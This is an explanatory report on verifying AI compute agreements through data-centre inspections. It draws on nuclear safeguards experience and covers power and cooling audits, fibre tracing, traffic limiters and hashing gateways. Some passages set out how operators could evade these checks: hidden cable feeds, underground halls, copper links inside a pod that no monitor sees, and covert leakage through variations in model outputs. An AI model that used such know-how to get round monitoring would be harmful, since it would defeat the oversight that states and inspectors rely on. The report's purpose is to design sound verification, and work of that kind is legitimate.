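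Inspectors can't just add up the equipment ratings, because data centers deliberately duplicate much of their equipment. A 100 MW site might have three 50 MW transformers so that it can keep running if one fails. The ratings total 150 MW, and inspectors would need to know what prevents the operator from using all of it. If a switch allows only two transformers to operate at once, inspectors could seal the switch. Otherwise they would have to meter all three transformers.

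Together, the cables near the racks can also carry more power than the site can supply. NVIDIA recommends sizing them for the highest power setting, but the site may be planned for less because the racks don't all need their maximum at the same time. NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW site lists 40,000 Rubin accelerators, which would fill about 556 racks. At 227 kW per rack, the cables could carry 126 MW, excluding power for cooling. This extra capacity would not show that the site has a hidden 26 MW source, but the racks could use one if it existed.

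Backup generators could provide extra power for as long as they had fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running 5 MW around the clock would take about 30,000 litres a day, or about one tanker truckload. Those deliveries would be hard to hide for months. A gas turbine fed by its own pipeline needs no trucks, so inspectors would have to trace the gas supply as well as the cables.

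Once the site is running, inspectors can compare the electricity coming in with what the halls, the cooling and everything else use. With an error of 1%, the balance for a 100 MW site would be off by about 1 MW, so a hidden 5 MW load on a declared feed should show up. But a separate cable from a nearby factory to a hidden hall would not appear in the balance. Inspectors could find that cable only by searching for it, ideally while the trenches were open.

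### How many accelerators the power can run

The declared power puts a limit on the number of accelerators:

number of accelerators = site power / (overhead × power per accelerator)

The overhead is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The remaining power goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks data centers, assumes in its *Methodology* that the overhead at peak load is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

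A 100 MW site with a power overhead ratio of 1.25 has 80 MW for computing. If each accelerator and its share of the server draw 1.6 kW, the site can run 50,000 accelerators. An undeclared 5 MW feed would power another 2,500.

But 1.6 kW per accelerator is too low for the newest hardware. A Rubin rack uses 227 kW for 72 accelerators, or 3.15 kW each, so the same site could run only about half as many at full power. The table also includes the published layouts.

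| Basis | Site power per accelerator | In 100 MW | On a 5 MW feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older accelerator, 1.6 kW, overhead 1.25 | 2.0 kW | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Rubin at full power, 3.15 kW, overhead 1.25 | 3.9 kW | 25,400 | 1,270 |
| Rubin, Supermicro's layout | 4.3 kW | 23,040 | 1,152 |
| Rubin, NVIDIA's specification with power management | 2.5 kW | 40,000 | 2,000 |

Supermicro's figure is lower than the simple calculation because a data center also needs network switches and storage. Sixteen racks at 227 kW use 3.6 MW of the 5 MW, which leaves 1.4 MW for switches, storage, cooling and losses. NVIDIA reaches 40,000 with software that shifts power between racks and keeps most accelerators below their maximum. This works better for running finished models than for training new ones, which takes more power.

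To get an upper limit, an inspector should therefore use the lowest power at which the accelerators are still useful. For this site the limit is at least 40,000 accelerators, and more if the operator is willing to run them more slowly. A chip's power rating can also change late in its development. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* describes an increase in the Rubin's own power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kW. If nothing else in the rack changed, that increase cut the number of Rubins a 100 MW site could run at full power from about 30,000 to 25,400.

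Even an exact power figure would not identify the chips. The same 80 MW could run old accelerators, new ones or ordinary servers that do no AI work, and these differ enormously in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* measures that capacity by the equivalent number of NVIDIA H100s, an accelerator from 2022. It estimates that the Omaha site has 237 MW of electrical power for computing and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2028 the site should have 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s, so its computing capacity would more than quadruple while its power grew by two-thirds.

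A limit written in megawatts would allow more computing every time chips became more efficient. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computing from its electricity use, but they think such rough estimates may reveal only large violations. Inspectors would have to open the racks to find out which chips a site has.

The hidden 5 MW hall shows what is at stake. In the 8-bit arithmetic common in training, one Rubin matches almost nine H100s, so 1,152 of them match about 10,200. Scher and Thiergart gave 5,000 chips as an example of a data center small enough to escape notice but still able to contribute to a large, distributed training run. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If the hall achieved 40% of its theoretical speed, it could perform that many in two weeks. (Leading models now take far more.)

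### Using the cooling as a cross-check

A hidden hall also has to get rid of its heat, and this is harder to conceal than the cable. For water cooling,

flow in litres per second = heat in kW / (4.18 × temperature rise in °C)

If a data center draws 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches its racks, a 5 MW feed delivers 4 MW to them. Removing that heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes 96 litres a second. At a speed of 2 metres a second, that flow needs a supply pipe 25 cm across and a return pipe of the same size. Each is about 25 times as wide as the pipe with a 1 cm bore that inspectors had to worry about at Rokkasho.

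Inspectors can trace coolant pipes from the outdoor cooling units to the racks, just as they trace power feeds. They can also add up the cooling capacity listed on the units' nameplates and compare the total with the declared power. If a site has 100 MW of power and 150 MW of cooling, the operator should explain the difference.

This comparison works only for large discrepancies. Engineers size cooling for the hottest day of the year and add spare units, so a declared system could probably absorb another 4 MW for most of the year. The equipment needed also depends on the climate. Rubin racks can run on coolant at 45 °C, which outside air alone can often cool. According to NVIDIA's guidance, a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year. Inspectors would therefore have to compare sites in similar climates.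 They would do better to look for branch pipes, which a hall would need even if it shared the declared cooling system.

### What satellite images and permits already reveal

Outsiders can already learn a lot about a data center without visiting it. Epoch AI, for example, compiles a public database of large AI sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements.

Its researchers recognize a modern AI data center by the cooling equipment around it or on its roof, the rows of backup generators and the substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show when a company clears the land and puts on the roofs. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 cm or better let the researchers count the fans on each cooling unit, which they use to estimate the power of the computers inside. In the United States, permits often provide the missing details. Companies need an air-quality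 permit for diesel generators, and the application may give their number and rating or even include blueprints.

Estimates of power capacity based on cooling equipment can be very accurate. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

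OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, is one of the best-documented sites, yet Epoch AI's six estimates of the power of each building ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, but the range is wide enough to hide ten 5 MW feeds. Baker and colleagues therefore seem right to treat satellite images as a supplement to tracing the cables, not a substitute for it.

Overhead images are more useful for finding whole sites. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the area, found newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana. But as of 3 December 2026, they estimate that their database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing (plausible range 30% to 79%). Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so much of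 the gap may be data centers that nobody has tried to hide. Some buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's accelerators.

A state that wanted to hide a data center would have more options. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant, where its electricity use would attract little attention. Inspectors would then need a tip from someone who worked there or a discrepancy in the chip records.

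The published methods also lack details needed to repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's methodology does not detail how to analyse the images, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a similar model, sells its results to companies. An inspectorate would need its own trained analysts. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check declarations and plan inspections, and they could show when digging starts at a data center site.

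### Keeping up with the builders

That warning would have to come quickly. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI follows. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Rokkasho has been under construction for 33 years, although JNFL originally planned for four.

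At first, inspectors visited Rokkasho every three months. On that schedule, an inspector would visit an 18-month data center project six times and could easily miss a trench that stayed open for only ten days. During the few months of earthworks, an inspector would probably have to live near the site, or the operator would have to agree to cameras overlooking the trenches.

Preparation would also have to be faster. At Rokkasho, the IAEA still had no settled approach after six years of preparation before construction. A company could plan, build and open several data centers in that time. The inspectorate would need its questionnaire, access rights and staff in place before anyone announced a site. It would also need a rule for plans that change during construction, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

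Data center inspectors would have some advantages over their predecessors at Rokkasho. Companies tend to reuse their designs, which is how Epoch AI recognized the buildings in Mississippi. Once inspectors had checked one Amazon data center thoroughly, they could concentrate on how the next one differed. Large sites also open in stages, so tracing the cables in the first building could help inspectors check the cable trenches of the third. Radiation would not close the halls once they began operating, so an inspector who missed a switchboard could go back the following month if the agreement allowed it. But a cable under a concrete floor would be almost as hard to reach as a pipe in one of Rokkasho's cells.

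## Data centers: checking network links and installing monitoring points

A hidden computing hall would need a network connection as well as power, because somebody has to load a model onto its accelerators and retrieve the results. The connection is much easier to hide than the power supply. A 5 MW feed needs a bundle of cables several centimetres across, while a coated optical fibre is about a quarter of a millimetre thick.

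### From the rack to the outside world

A large AI data center contains several networks. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that the fastest links join the accelerators within a rack so that they can work almost as one processor. These links are usually copper, which is cheap but works at such speeds only over 3 to 5 metres. Optical fibres join the racks into pods, often of a few hundred accelerators, and connect the pods and halls to one another. Other fibres lead to the storage systems that hold training data and saved models. A few leave the site, carrying users' requests, the models' answers and administrators' commands.

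The internal networks carry by far the most data. Cisco (2026) puts the bandwidth of a rack at 3.2 to 12.8 terabits a second in a traditional data center and at more than 100 in the internal network of an AI data center.

Cankaya estimates the outside traffic for a pod of 256 older accelerators. Answering users at full speed, the pod produces 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each takes up about 250 bytes with its formatting:

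385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 MB a second, or 0.77 Gb/s

A site with 200,000 accelerators has just under 800 such pods and sends out about 600 Gb/s. According to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a single link between racks can already carry 800 Gb/s. Inspectors would therefore have few outside links to watch, but a missed link could carry as much traffic as the site sends to all its users.

### Fibre entries and spare ducts

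Inspectors could treat each fibre entry like a penetration in one of Rokkasho's cell walls. Each entry needs a declared purpose, a traced route and a recorded end point. Inspectors would record the duct, the number of fibres in the cable, the panel where each fibre ends and the company at the far end. As with penetrations, they would have to check that every entry on the list appears in the drawings, and vice versa.

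Many fibres are unused at first. EXFO, which makes fibre-testing equipment, says links between campus buildings have high fibre counts spread over several conduits. An unused fibre is like a spare sleeve in a shielding wall, so inspectors would list it and seal its ends. They would also want plugs and seals on empty ducts, since a contractor can push a new cable through one years later.

Cooling controls, fire alarms and the power company's meters often have their own outside lines. A declaration limited to the computer network would leave out these lines, just as the IAEA's questionnaire for reprocessing plants leaves out ventilation and steam.

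While trenches and floors are open, inspectors can count the ducts, photograph them and push a rod through each one to find out where it ends. They should check the ducts before the overhead cable trays, because the trays can usually still be reached by ladder once the ducts are enclosed in a concrete slab.

Tracing every internal link by hand would be impractical. A site with 50,000 accelerators, each with one network link, has at least 50,000 links, and tracing them at one minute each would take 833 hours. Inspectors would have to rank the links, as they ranked Rokkasho's pipes, and check every link that leaves a pod, a hall or the site. Designers could make this easier by putting each pod behind a partition with one opening for fibres, so that inspectors could count the fibres passing through it.

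### Measuring a fibre with reflected light

The optical time-domain reflectometer that inspectors can use to check their own cables also works on the operator's fibres. It plots the small amount of light that the glass scatters back along its whole length, producing a trace that slopes gently downward. A joint appears as a small step, a connector as a spike, and the end of the fibre as a drop into noise.

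Suppose the drawings show a 620-metre fibre between two halls, but the reflection from its end arrives after 8.6 microseconds. By the earlier formula, the fibre is 877 metres long. Contractors leave coils of slack at joints, which might explain 20 or 30 metres of the difference. Inspectors would want to see the fibre's route to account for the other 230 or so.

A 10-nanosecond pulse can distinguish features about a metre apart, so two joints closer than that look like one. A longer pulse reaches further but shows less detail.

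The trace also shows where light is lost. A good joint loses about 1% of the light, while a splitter that diverts half of it would show up as a large step. Smaller losses are harder to interpret, so inspectors should see every joint on an important route before the contractor closes its box.

Contractors already test new fibres, and EXFO treats checks of fibre and joint quality as a normal step before a link goes into service. Testing all 864 fibres in a large cable, at 30 seconds each, would take just over seven hours. Inspectors could attend part of this work and keep copies of the results, much as they did with tank calibrations at Rokkasho. However, a reflectometer can test a fibre only if the inspector has found one of its ends, so inspectors would still have to search the ducts and walls for undeclared fibres.

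### Leaving room for the monitors

Adding data lines to the finished plant at Tokai was almost impossible. A finished data center is easier to modify because workers can enter it at any time, but some early choices are still expensive to reverse.

One is the type of fibre. A passive tap is a splitter that diverts part of the light to a monitor without interrupting the link. This weakens the signal, so engineers have to include the loss in their plan for the link, as Crook and Carpenter point out in *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*. Cankaya considers passive taps impractical on multimode fibre, a cheaper type for short distances, because no suitable amplifier exists for its signals. An operator who installed multimode fibre might have to replace the optical transmitters, and probably the fibre too, before inspectors could tap the link.

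The table sets out what an inspectorate might ask for, based on these constraints and on the experience at Rokkasho.

| Equipment | What to settle during construction |
|---|---|
| Traffic monitors at the site boundary | One room where all outside fibres end, with rack space, power and a backup unit |
| Traffic monitors between pods | Single-mode fibre and a signal strong enough to share |
| Power meters | Space for a sensor around each feed, so that nobody has to shut down a hall to fit one |
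| Cameras | A clear view of fibre panels, duct covers and equipment doors, but not of staff screens |
| Seals | Panels and duct covers that close and can take a seal |
| Inspectors' own cables | A closed conduit from each instrument to the inspectors' room |

Monitoring the boundary looks cheap. Cankaya calculates that even if outside traffic were 100 times his estimate, the parts would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. He estimates that taps on the storage network would cost 0.3% to 0.5% as much as the site, and taps on the optical links between accelerators 0.2% to 1.5%. For a site like Colossus 1, 1.5% is about $140 million.

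The copper links inside a rack are the hardest to monitor. A copper tap has to read the signal and resend it electronically, whereas a piece of glass can split the light in an optical link. Cankaya estimates that tapping copper would require help from the manufacturer and at least a year of preparation. Google's pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators, so a single pod could complete a large training run without sending anything past a monitor placed between pods.

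### Limiting the links instead of reading them

Scher and Thiergart propose the simpler measure of making the links between pods too slow for training. Training a large model across many pods requires a constant exchange of corrections to the model, while inference, when a finished model answers users, requires little communication between pods. They suggest network equipment with a physical switch between, say, 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s, so that an inspector can see the setting. They want large training runs to take about 100 times as long.

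Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two accelerators each. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers, while answering text requests sent about 10 kB. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB a second, with peaks of around 700 kB.

They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for long periods between synchronizations. It cut the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronization still produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second, which the monitor detected.

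This is encouraging, but the test was small, and the monitoring software ran on the machines it was checking, so an operator could easily falsify its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge both limitations and add that they did not test reinforcement learning, which combines a lot of inference with a little conventional training. A hard limit would also interfere with legitimate work. Loading a 2 TB model at 1 MB a second would take 23 days, so the operator would need an exception, and inspectors would have to check how the operator used it.

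A full rack would need a higher limit. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design, not yet built, that would allow each rack of 72 accelerators 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB a second. The table compares this with estimates of what such a rack needs.

| Use of a 72-accelerator rack | Outside traffic per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Text inference, bare tokens | 1.4 MB | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |
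| Text inference with formatting | 27 MB | Scaled from Cankaya's pod |
| Inference with many images | 30–60 MB | Lucid Computing |
| Training a model with 671 billion parameters | About 260 GB | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |

Even the higher limit is about 1/2,000 of what conventional training needs. Lucid Computing would also send users' requests to racks at random, which would make it harder for racks to share partial results. It estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many accelerators, or 350 times as long. An AI model produced the analysis behind this figure, and nobody has tested it on hardware. The operator would also have to move web searches, code execution and similar tools out of the racks, which Lucid Computing calls the heaviest burden on developers.

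The advantage of such limits is that construction inspectors can check them partly by looking. Inspectors have to confirm that every link out of a pod passes through a limiter and that no other link exists.

### Recording the traffic

A monitor that records a link's traffic can reveal more than a limiter, but a 400 Gb/s link at full speed carries 50 GB a second, far too much to store. Amodo Design therefore tested whether equipment could compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of each packet as it arrived.

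A server with a 32-core processor kept up with the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, a realistic size for most traffic. It fell behind with every method tried when packets were the minimum 64 bytes. A programmable network card did worse, and its built-in encryption hardware reached only 162 Gb/s because the data had to cross the card's memory twice.

The server would occupy two units of rack height per link, so a hundred links would need 200 units, or almost five full racks. That much space is hard to find in a finished hall. Amodo Design expected custom chips to be much smaller but had not yet tested them. It also had not tried the 1.6 Tb/s links that were coming into use in 2026.

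Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention two other prototypes, Ulyssean's physical tap in 2025 and Amodo Design's own speed limiter for individual servers in 2026. These are all tests of components. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* announces an 18-month trial of a complete system on 16 accelerators at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose how to attack the system without telling Lucid Computing in advance, and both have agreed to publish the failures.

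The same announcement cites a review by Amodo Design that rates assurance of tap installation, and physical security and audits, as "not on track". These are the tasks closest to what inspectors did at Rokkasho, and they have apparently received less attention than the algorithms.

### Where the comparison with plutonium is weakest

An illustrative 2 TB model crosses a 10 Gb/s link in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. In the earlier example, 8 kg of plutonium took 17 minutes to run through a narrow pipe. Removing the plutonium would leave a tank 40 litres short, but copying the model would leave the original on the operator's disks. No balance of receipts and shipments could reveal the copying, and an inspector who arrived an hour later would find nothing missing. Someone could also carry a copy out on a storage drive in a pocket, so monitoring the fibres is not enough.

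Accelerators are more like plutonium in this respect. They can't be copied over a network, and a full rack weighs more than a tonne. Construction checks can therefore verify an agreement that limits computing power more easily than one that tries to confine a particular model to a building.

Even then, a declared machine can do undeclared work. Rokkasho's cells can do little except separate plutonium and uranium, but an operator can switch an accelerator from inference to training in minutes without moving a cable. Power meters help only partly because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a finer measurement, the current flowing into a single accelerator, to check what its operator says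 it is doing.

Another approach is to erase everything in a machine's memory that the operator has not declared. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a system with NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators, mostly because writing to disks is slow. Erasing one tray without its disks would take about 43 minutes. An operator might accept that during maintenance but is unlikely to accept it every day.

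Hardware also changes quickly. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months (Uppsala University, 2026). A company that replaces its accelerators will often replace switches and cables too, making a detailed record of the old links of little use. The ducts, walls and fibre entries last much longer, so inspectors should focus on them during construction and plan to check the rest again at every refit.

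Inspectors can trace the fibres in a data center because there is no radiation to keep them out, but technicians can get in just as easily. Someone can move a fibre from one socket to another in less than a minute, while altering a pipe in one of Rokkasho's closed cells would be a major operation. Continuity of knowledge would therefore depend more on seals and cameras than it does in a radioactive cell. A broken seal would matter less, though, because inspectors could trace the fibres again.

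Standard layouts would make these checks faster. If a site has 800 pods built from the same drawing, an extra cable in one of them should stand out. Network switches can usually report which device is at the other end of each cable, so software could compare a whole hall with its drawings in minutes. But the reports come from the operator's own equipment, so inspectors would have to check a random sample by hand.

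### Secrets, and the monitor as a security risk

Operators have more to lose from a network monitor than JNFL had from a laser scan. The traffic contains customers' messages and sometimes the model itself, which may have cost billions of dollars to develop. Governments may also regard the models as strategic assets. A rival state that supplied a device attached to the fibres would be well placed to spy on this traffic. Even a plan showing where the fibres enter would help a saboteur.

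The usual answer is to let inspectors take away only hashes of the data. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for the site boundary that hashes all data entering and leaving. The operator keeps the data, and inspectors can later pick a hash and require the operator to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors.

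Inspectors would not have to check every record. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one with 96% probability, however many records there were. Random sampling was a poor way to find one altered pipe at Rokkasho, but a large undeclared workload is likely to leave many false records. Sampling would probably miss a short message hidden in a single record.

The gateway's design assumes that neither side trusts the other's electronics. Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and failed. In the gateway, a passive splitter gives the operator a copy of every bit that goes to the inspectors, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

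At Rokkasho, the IAEA had to withhold its readings from JNFL until the company had made its declaration. Showing a data center operator the hashes is safer, because the operator can't change data that has already passed through the gateway.

Nobody has built the gateway yet, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop every leak. Small variations in a model's legitimate answers could carry hidden information. They estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 Mb/s this way, enough to send out 1 TB in less than three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, and inspectors would have to confirm this by checking the ducts and walls.

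Reliability is another concern. In Cankaya's example, one pod earns $100,000 a day. At that rate, a one-hour failure at the boundary of a site with 800 pods would cost more than $3 million, so the operator would insist on a backup.

A limiter that measures only the volume of traffic is easier to accept because it doesn't need to read messages. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could supply its own limiter and connect the two in series. Data would then have to pass through both, so neither side would need to trust the other's device to enforce the limit. A volume-only limiter seems the better choice for a first agreement, even though it would reveal much less about what the accelerators were doing.

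Encryption may interfere with any monitor that reads content. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that such monitoring may conflict with the network encryption requirements of Security Level 5, a proposed standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. The gateway could hash encrypted data if the operator stored the keys and supplied them later for checking. Otherwise it has to sit where the data are unencrypted, which is also the point a spy would most want to access. The operator and inspectors would need to choose between these options before anyone laid out the fibre room, because the choice determines which cables have to pass through the monitor.
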